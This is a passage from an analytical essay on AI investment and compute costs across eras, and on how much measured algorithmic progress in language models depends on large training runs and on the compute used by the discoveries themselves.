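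The owners of the largest data centres are spending far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together plan to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Without SpaceX, the figure is $740 billion. The same four companies invested $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026).

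Only a small part of this money goes to the search for new algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. They need much of that share to serve customers. Axios reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. During such a shortage, chips used to serve customers are unavailable for experiments. Practical use may therefore slow research at first, and speed it up only when the revenue has paid for new machines.

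The loop seems to be approaching limits. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in one day at the end of October, partly because of worries about this spending. Epoch AI notes that annual investment is already near $1 trillion, so accelerating further would require dramatic economic changes. Brown and Fogelson calculate that if spending on training frontier models kept growing at its recent pace, it would exceed the world's economic output by 2040. They conclude that unless AI causes very fast economic growth, spending will have to slow and progress may again depend on slower improvements in hardware.

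Spending on general computing in the United States rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of the economy in 2000. Its share then fell after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests this happened because people had already bought most of the computers they wanted. It expects AI spending to avoid a similar decline if AI can do a large share of human work, but it doesn't treat that outcome as certain.

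### What a modern model would have cost in 1946 and 2012

In the past, the loop between results and funding could not have gone far if a dollar bought almost no compute. Brown and Fogelson argue that this was the real obstacle, and that early researchers could not have overcome it by spending more. To support this, they estimate the cost of 10^26 FLOP, roughly what a model like Claude Opus requires, on machines from three different years. The first two estimates include the machine and its electricity, and the third uses the price of renting a chip.

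| Machine | Cost at the time | FLOP for that cost | Cost of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $724,000 over nine years | 1.4 × 10^11 | about $9 × 10^21 |
| Titan supercomputer, 2012 | $127 million over seven years | 1.5 × 10^24 | $12 billion |
| Nvidia H100, 2026 | $1.50 an hour | 1.4 × 10^18 | $105 million |

On these figures, the job would have taken about 700 trillion ENIACs running for nine years, or 67 Titans running for seven. Brown and Fogelson write that the cost fell 719 trillion-fold between the first two machines, but their inputs give about 719 billion, so they appear to have written "trillion" for "billion". The economist William Nordhaus, whom Epoch AI cites, found that the cost of computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006, which is much closer to the corrected figure.

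The error matters because they then compare growth in hardware efficiency with growth in investment. They put investment growth at 1.5-fold a year until 2012, or about 4.2 × 10^11-fold over 66 years, and conclude that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more. With the corrected figure, it grew only 1.7 times more, so the contrast they draw for the years before 2012 would almost disappear.

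A second problem, though, works in their favour. Their growth rates for investment, 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold since, are the rates Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute. Training compute is spending multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, so its growth includes improvements in hardware. To get the growth in spending, one has to divide the growth in compute by the hardware improvement.

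| Change over the period | 1946–2012 | 2012–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 7.2 × 10^11 | 114 |
| Training compute per model | 4.2 × 10^11 | 7.4 × 10^8 |
| Implied spending per model | 0.6 | 6.5 million |

Spending per model hardly changed in the first period, and almost all the growth in training compute came from better hardware. In the second period, most of the growth came from higher spending. Brown and Fogelson set out to show this, and it agrees with what Thompson and colleagues found.

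The individual numbers are rough. With Sevilla and colleagues' unrounded doubling time, the 0.6 becomes about 2, and the uncertainty range for that doubling time allows anything from a 200-fold fall in spending to a 2,700-fold rise. Both are tiny compared with the 7.2 × 10^11-fold improvement in hardware. The 114-fold improvement since 2012 is also rough because it compares speeds at different precisions. Titan's speed is for numbers with about 16 significant digits, while the H100's is for numbers with two or three, which are precise enough for neural networks but much easier to multiply.

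### How much more compute earlier researchers could have bought

Brown and Fogelson's claim about discovery requires only that researchers could have had enough extra compute to find the next method sooner. Money could sometimes have bought that much, though no budget in 1946 could have paid for a model like Claude Opus.

A budget k times larger than usual buys today what the usual budget will buy after log₂ k doublings in computation per dollar. Between ENIAC and Titan, each doubling took about 20 months on average. A budget 100 times larger therefore saved about 11 years of waiting, and one 1,000 times larger saved about 17, which is a long time in a research career but a small part of the time between Shannon and Claude.

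AI research seems to have gone the other way, toward cheaper machines. By Moravec's account, researchers had access to machines worth $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. This thousandfold drop cancelled out the improvement in hardware. If a laboratory had used a $10 million machine in 1990, with the same computing power per dollar, it would have had about a billion instructions per second instead of the usual million. In 1997, AI programs on ordinary computers still ran at several hundred million instructions per second.

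Moravec told Hanson in their 1998 exchange that AI could never have bought a serious supercomputer, even by pooling "the few millions spent on it over decades". He probably underestimated the budgets. One computing programme, MIT's Project MAC, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, according to the National Research Council. Even so, MIT would have had to save that share for 13 years to buy a $10 million machine, leaving nothing for salaries. Most supercomputers also went to weapons laboratories and codebreakers, and even the national weather service had to use cheaper ones.

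He also considered taking the equipment from 99 percent of AI sites and giving it to the rest. Each of those sites would have had a hundred times as much compute, which he equated with about seven years of hardware progress because computers were by then improving faster. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, even that would have increased progress, since the remaining money would still have given each chosen site ten times as much as before. Moravec's objection is still serious for a field that depends on the funding loop, because the researchers who lose their machines also train students and argue for the next budget.

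Expensive machines could also be poor value. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical trying to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He tried half a dozen approaches but never got more than about 40 million instructions per second, because the processors spent so much time exchanging data. His desktop workstation ran at 20 million, so two of them would have matched the Connection Machine. A thousand times the budget would therefore have bought much less than a thousand times the useful compute, at least for programs that were hard to split up.

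By 2012, hardware efficiency was no longer the obstacle. Sevilla and colleagues' trend for milestone models starts that year at around 10^17 FLOP, which would have cost about $12 at Titan's rates. At the same rates, $1.2 million would have bought 10^22 FLOP, a level the trend did not reach until about 2020. A real project would have cost a good deal more, because few people yet knew how to train one network on thousands of processors, but a large company or a government could easily have afforded compute on this scale. Funders had little reason to pay for it before AlexNet, and Karpathy's memory of having no clear use for a bigger computer in 2011 suggests that few researchers were asking them to.

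## How much measured algorithmic progress depends on large training runs

Training compute grew so quickly after 2012 that it is hard to tell from finished models how much improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. The best-known estimate is that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Much of that gain may come from two changes that became more valuable as training runs grew, rather than from a steady flow of discoveries.

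### Inferring a halving time from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. For each one they knew the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and how well the model predicted a standard text, either Wikipedia articles or a collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a formula for how the loss L falls as models and datasets grow:

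L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants to estimate from the data. To allow for better methods, they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

A newer model therefore counts as having more parameters and more training text than it has. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b and doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The preferred version of the formula gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

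Ho and colleagues extrapolate this trend to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so even by their figures scale contributed more than methods did. They warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

The formula attributes any improvement that N and D don't explain to the passage of time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Transformer is 10 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 100 times as efficient at 2025 budgets, and that nobody invents anything in between. Measured against the LSTM, methods seem to improve by 39 percent a year for seven years, although only the size of the training runs changed.

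Ho and colleagues' preferred formula is open to this error because it uses the same exponents α and β for every design. They also tried versions in which the exponents could differ or change over time, and these predicted the held-out models almost as well. So we can't tell from their data whether methods improved by the same factor at every scale or mainly at large ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single measure of capability and found faster progress than the earlier study, but it still had too little data to analyse how progress depends on scale.

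Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that estimates can also be biased because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the fitted model underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress over time, and the reverse happens if they use more. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year could be estimated as 93 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second.

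Controlled experiments put β at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill's first-pass reading is that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Because the rate compounds, applying that correction to the whole estimate would shrink the gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. A threefold gain is hard to believe, since controlled tests of the Transformer alone show a larger one, and Whitfill notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Still, the calculation shows that the 22,000-fold estimate can't support strong conclusions.

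### Removing the improvements one at a time

The alternative is to train models with and without each improvement. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
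| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights | 1.67 |
| Marking each word's position by rotating its vector (rotary encoding) instead of adding a wave pattern | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer response curve for the neurons, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the training steps | under 1.05 |

These are useful improvements, but small ones. They also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains together, including the one from replacing the LSTM, they got 21.7, but a Transformer with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Similarly, the changes that separate a 2017-style Transformer from a modern one should have multiplied to 3.55 and came to 1.33. (That last figure is soft, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted trends gives 2.7.)

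They explain the shortfall by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Measuring the value of modern engines by that swap would exaggerate it, and the same is true of the other parts. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of total progress that multiplies gains from separate papers.

Some improvements were too awkward to test on such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these together and then by 7.9 gives only about 76. The rest of the 22,000 must come from something else, unless that figure is a large overestimate.

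### The Transformer's growing lead

Their main candidate is scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the size of the training steps for both. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute C:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

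The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's at equal loss. This ratio grows in proportion to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, where 0.093 is the Transformer's scaling exponent and 0.067 is the LSTM's. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

The gain of 7.9 is for a total loss of 5.3. At a total loss of 4.4, which takes a Transformer about 27 times as much compute, the gain is 29. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. This is a little above other estimates from about that time. Hernandez and Brown found that a Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 translation system, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of 20 to 50 from the original Transformer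 paper's results.

The later refinements to the Transformer barely changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for the 2017-style version and 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as no real difference, which is fair over a short range of compute. Taken literally, though, the gap would double the value of the refinements over seven orders of magnitude of compute, so they are only approximately "scale-invariant".

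### From Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's

The other big scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule of thumb for dividing a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that favoured larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow roughly in proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that principle.

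Under the formulas Gundlach and colleagues use, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would have 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens by Kaplan's rule, or about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens by Chinchilla's. The Chinchilla model would reach a lower loss. Training by Chinchilla's rule would take only about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP to match the Kaplan model's loss, so the compute-equivalent gain is 3.4.

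That factor depends heavily on the budget. The same formulas give the following values.

| Budget under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The two rules agree at around 10^19 FLOP and recommend increasingly different models above it. Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's requires no new network design or training procedure. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measuring it, by assuming Chinchilla's formula was correct and working out how much extra compute Kaplan's rule would have required. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many historical models followed, so some developers may never have used Kaplan's.

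### Adding it up

The current version of the paper reports a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM for a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit using logarithms. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. A factor of about 6.5 remains between 3,360 and 22,000, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to data, tokenizers, errors in their exponents or many small factors they didn't test.

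Many summaries quote other totals. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 in a conference abstract, and both Epoch AI and Forethought cite more than 20,000 from an earlier version, partly because they follow the trend to the larger computing budgets of 2025. The share due to scale-dependent changes has stayed near 90 percent while the total has changed severalfold, so the share is probably the safer number to remember.

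Measured algorithmic progress is much smaller at small compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have contributed a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would give in a decade. Forethought, working from the earlier version, calculates that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 13 months with budgets held at 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months as budgets actually grew. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

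The choice of reference can also create or remove the trend. For a series of ever-larger Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. Both figures are correct, but a laboratory in 2023 could use only the second to judge whether it was still learning anything new.

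### Tests on slightly larger models

Sanderson and colleagues tested several of the same methods on scaled-down versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and recorded how many steps each needed to match the unmodified model's final loss.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
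|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some earlier words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The researchers had predicted that normalization and rotary encoding would help at every scale and that sparse attention would help only at larger scales. The results went in the predicted directions, as they did for multi-query attention. But the combined gain from the methods they call compute-independent fell by almost half in the larger model, which is strange if the methods' value doesn't depend on compute. The 0.96 figure for sparse attention has the same flaw as the one for multi-query attention, since the larger model with sparse attention finished with a clearly lower loss than the unmodified one (3.418 against 3.542).

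Fifty thousand steps is less than a tenth of the standard model's full training run, so some of these figures may reflect early learning speed more than final performance. Two sizes are also too few to distinguish a trend from chance.

Describing the project for Epoch AI, Josephson went further, writing that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". He attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to compute-dependent methods. The experiments can't show that developing these advances required large amounts of compute, because they measured how much known methods helped at two small sizes. The team also never trained an LSTM for comparison or tested a mixture-of-experts model, and took those gains from published results.

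### Stretching small experiments to large budgets

The most serious weakness in Gundlach and colleagues' total is that their experiments used far less compute than the budgets they describe. Their largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger. Even the gain of 29 seems to be extrapolated beyond their data, because their fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need around 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss.

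Extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. The two exponents differ by 0.026. If the true difference is a quarter smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is much smaller, at most 0.001, but it reflects only how well the curve fits the training runs. It doesn't account for the possibility that training the LSTM another way would have produced a different curve. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every test that varied the exponents.

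Epoch AI points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale, so a trend that is straight for small models may bend for larger ones. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that supports the direction of the result, since it also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite studies in which changing the architecture hardly affected the exponent, so not every new design brings a steeper curve.

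### Whether the LSTM got a fair trial

The LSTM in these experiments had one layer and followed a strong recipe from 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse at every size and scaled less well. They also removed dropout from the recipe, which lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. These choices helped the LSTM, so it was not a deliberately weak baseline.

Still, researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They also left out later LSTM variants, which might have scaled better. More tuning might also narrow the gap, as it did for plain gradient descent. For years researchers considered that method much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

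The Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM also depends on the length of the text. In these runs, each training passage was 128 tokens long, and the LSTM's training propagated errors back through only 32 tokens at a time. The 32-token limit may have worsened the LSTM's results, but the short passages probably helped it relative to the Transformer, because Transformers gain more from long contexts. If so, the Transformer's advantage on long documents could be larger than measured.

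A better LSTM would reduce the total gain. It would also mean that some of the advantage credited to the Transformer came from researchers all working on the same design.

### Mixture-of-experts gains may also grow

In an ordinary (dense) Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters without using more computation per token.

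Gundlach and colleagues assigned this design a constant gain of 2, based on earlier studies. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They found that the gain rises as a power of the compute budget, and that it also rises as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a design that activates 3.1 percent of its experts.

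They then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with about a seventh of the computation. This is a much better check than anyone has made for the LSTM because it was at a realistic scale. But it confirms the size of the gain at only one budget, so the claim that the gain grows still depends on the smaller runs.

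Replacing the constant 2 with 7 raises the total from 3,360 to about 11,800, and scale-dependent changes then make up 97 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. A value of 7 is probably too high for 2023, because Tian and colleagues used a sparser and better-tuned design than most earlier models had. Still, the substitution strengthens the case for scale dependence, while adding to doubts about the exact total.

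### Better data counted as better algorithms

Ho and colleagues can't tell whether a newer model needs less training text because its algorithm learns more from the same text or because the text is better. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better text explains most of the gain, and that developers from 2022 to 2024 largely just enlarged their models and datasets. He sees more real algorithmic change since then, including new training rules and attention designs.

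In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a gain of 12, while changing the recipe over the same period gave a gain of 3.7.

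The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold. They started with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so their figure for recipes leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the biggest change in Gundlach and colleagues' account. They also note that small models benefit most from careful filtering, as Mohri and colleagues' experiments suggest, so data may matter less at the frontier. Finally, they measured how well models answer questions, where educational text obviously helps, while Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict encyclopedia and Treebank text, where it may help less.

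A fall in the cost of training a model can combine several kinds of progress. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while Karpathy's nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, costs $73 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips better and 8-fold from better data. The guess is plausible, and it attributes less of the saving to learning algorithms than to data.

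*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain, with algorithmic progress cutting the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this gain can come from replacing the LSTM. Because the target loss also stayed fixed, the result is some evidence against the view that algorithms improve little without growing compute budgets. However, training time also falls when software keeps the chips busier, and that gain doesn't show up in a FLOP count.

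Some data improvements seem to save compute only because part of the compute isn't counted. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. This looks like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. To the extent that recent progress depends on distillation or on text written by other models, efficiency gains in small models depend on large training runs.

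### From more valuable methods to earlier discoveries

The totals are uncertain, but scale clearly made some known methods more valuable. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew within or close to the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and the efficiency lost to Kaplan's mistake grows with the compute budget under any plausible version of the formulas. But this doesn't show that people found the Transformer or Chinchilla's rule sooner because they had more compute.

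Gundlach and colleagues' own results count against that conclusion for the Transformer, which was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP. Such a run takes 17 minutes at 10^12 FLOP per second, which was within the peak speed of a good graphics card in 2012. Someone who had thought of the modern Transformer that year could have seen its advantage within a morning. That scenario relies on hindsight, and a clumsy first version might have looked no better than an LSTM until someone tried it at a larger size, which is Forethought's argument about discoverability. Still, the delay seems to have had more to do with nobody having the idea than with a lack of computing power.

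Chinchilla's rule is a stronger candidate. At 10^19 FLOP there was nothing to gain from it, and at 10^20 the saving was small enough to miss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests two reasons why Kaplan's earlier rule wasn't corrected until 2022: the correction made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding the error required a series of expensive runs. On either account, limited compute delayed the correction. But later studies traced the error partly to leaving some parameters out of the count and to using the same warm-up period, the gradual start of training, for every model. A careful group could have corrected both in small experiments, so more compute may only have made the mistake costly enough for researchers to look for it.

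Showing that scale brought a discovery forward requires knowing what researchers tried on smaller machines and whether they rejected something that later worked. It also requires knowing how much compute the original discovery used, because a method found on a modest machine did not have to wait for a large one. A comparison between groups whose compute differed for reasons unrelated to their ideas would be better evidence. Whitfill recommends measuring progress itself through random assignment, or through an accident that changes a laboratory's compute without changing its algorithms, and the same approach would work for discovery. Rerunning old methods at new sizes can't replace such a comparison, because only methods that somebody found can be rerun.

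## How much compute the discoveries themselves used

A paper that introduces a new method usually describes the models behind its results, and often the chips too, so readers can estimate how much compute the published experiments used. Barnett did this for 36 methods used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the experiments for many of them used little compute. These estimates are the most direct evidence against the idea that discovering algorithms takes a lot of compute.

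### The bill for 36 methods

The catalogue covers only the main stage of training, called pretraining, and only methods that the developers used. For each method, Barnett estimated the FLOP used for every model in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison, and added up the estimates. Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips.

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. Eight of those nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking that the results are as good doesn't require training a whole model. Some still required a lot of hardware. Developing one 2021 technique for splitting a model across chips took almost no FLOP by this measure, but the tests ran on a system with the speed of about 480 H100s.

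Barnett then asked how many of the methods would have fitted under a limit on compute. Training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs a little over $2,000 on rented H100s in 2026. A cap at that amount of compute would have ruled out only about half the methods (15 of the 36, by the figures in Barnett's appendix). A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half, but that result is less certain because the appendix gives a hardware speed for only 23 methods, 14 of which fit. The two caps exclude different methods, and only 13 clearly fit under both.

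Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A limit on the number of chips restricts researchers less than it seems to, because they can run the chips for longer. In about a week, eight H100s can do as much computation as it took to train GPT-2, and in a year they can do 50 times as much.

Excluding negligible cases, the number of operations used to discover a new method grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on these experiments roughly doubled annually. This doesn't necessarily mean that later methods needed more compute, since people with bigger machines run bigger experiments. Barnett found that the number of operations used rose with hardware speed. If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s,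 and compute caps that would have mattered little in 2024 might start to matter.

### The Transformer on a machine from 1989

The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. They ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which could have finished them in five and a half days at peak speed.

The table compares that with three other entries. The costs use the earlier H100 rental price of $1.50 per 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The last column uses the speed Witbrock and Zagha measured on IBM's GF11, counting six operations per connection.

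| Published experiments | FLOP | Rental cost, 2026 | Time on GF11, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens (2015) | 9 × 10^18 | $10 | 53 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | $43 | 230 years |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | $670 | 3,600 years |
| Chinchilla's scaling law (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 | $110,000 | 615,000 years |

The Transformer experiments would cost less than a restaurant meal for two today, but they were out of reach in 1990. Extrapolating back from 2026 with the version of Moore's law used in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives a 1990 cost of about $11 million. That is probably far too low, since one of the fastest neural network machines of the time would have needed two centuries to run them.

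Someone in 1990 wouldn't have had to repeat the whole paper to see the Transformer's advantage, but compute was still a binding constraint. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the Transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM in runs of about 10^15 FLOP. One such run would have taken two days on GF11 if the model had fit in memory, but it was about 20 times too large for each processor's memory. On Carnegie Mellon's Convex C-1, the run would have taken about three years.

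In 2012, the full set of Transformer experiments would have cost about $3,400 at the Titan supercomputer's rates. A shortage of compute is therefore a poor explanation for why nobody developed the Transformer in 2013, though it is a good one for 1990.

FlashAttention was designed for graphics processors, so it would have been pointless before they existed, whatever the budget. The 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP is also more than the idea needed. FlashAttention gives the same answer as ordinary attention, so a few passes are enough to check that it works, and full training runs mostly demonstrate the speed-up. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats had published a related memory-saving version of attention six months earlier, using about 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

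### What the published figures leave out

The totals omit failed and preliminary experiments, which could be most of the work. If every method took ten times its published compute, 15 of the 36 would fit under the GPT-2 cap, instead of 21. At a hundred times the published compute, 12 would fit. Both estimates assume that the negligible cases stay negligible. The result weakens, but only a very large correction would overturn it.

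The search for an algorithm can use vastly more compute than the published run, and the true ratio is unknown. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set AI agents to improve the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's weights, in a small training contest. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of H200 chip time, the agents had cut the number of training steps by 2 percent, from 2,990 to 2,930. The whole search used roughly ten times GPT-2's training compute, but a paper describing only the winning run would report around 1.4 chip-hours. The contest was already heavily optimized, so most discoveries have probably needed less searching.

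The catalogue also counts only the compute used in each method's own paper. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, is listed at 1.74 × 10^23 FLOP. That figure excludes the experiments for the Meta version it builds on, which used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, the most of any entry.

Secret work is harder to correct for. Barnett could count only published methods, and CSIS reports that US companies had already found some of DeepSeek's methods and kept them secret. In those cases, the published experiments come from a rediscovery, and outsiders don't know how much compute the original discovery used.

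Finally, Barnett gives every method equal weight, so a text-splitting tool counts as much as the Transformer. Weighting methods by their value would not clearly favour the compute argument, even though the most valuable methods are the ones that depend on scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, the switch to the Transformer made up most of the gain, but its published experiments used a fiftieth of GPT-2's compute. Chinchilla's rule made the second-largest contribution, and its experiments used about 50 times GPT-2's compute.

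Josephson argues that hardware controls will slow progress by making major compute-dependent methods harder to discover. The Transformer, by far the biggest of these methods, is a problem for this argument because researchers discovered it using eight chips, even though its benefits grew with scale. Chinchilla's scaling rule fits the argument much better.

### DeepSeek under export controls

If experiments that use little compute are often enough to discover algorithms, a shortage of compute might do little harm, and it might even help by forcing people to look for efficient methods. Many commentators drew that lesson from DeepSeek-V3. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, for example, says that "scarcity fosters innovation".

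In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast connections. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the links between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

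Slow links are a particular nuisance for a mixture-of-experts model, because every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. In the setup that Zhao, Deng and colleagues describe, 256 experts sit on eight servers, and the router picks eight experts for each token. If sending a token to another server takes time t, and the eight experts are on eight different servers, the token needs 8t. DeepSeek made two changes:

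- Each token crosses the network only once per server, and the faster links inside the server then pass it on to the right chips.
- The router may choose experts on at most four servers, which limits the time to 4t.

The second change alters the algorithm itself, since the router cannot always pick the experts it scores highest. DeepSeek also avoided a common way of splitting each layer across chips because it was inefficient on the H800's links. It also wrote DualPipe, a scheduling method that keeps the chips calculating while data is in transit.

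These are the clearest examples of a shortage leading to new methods. But the methods mostly compensate for slow links between chips, and a laboratory with ordinary H100s would have had less use for them.

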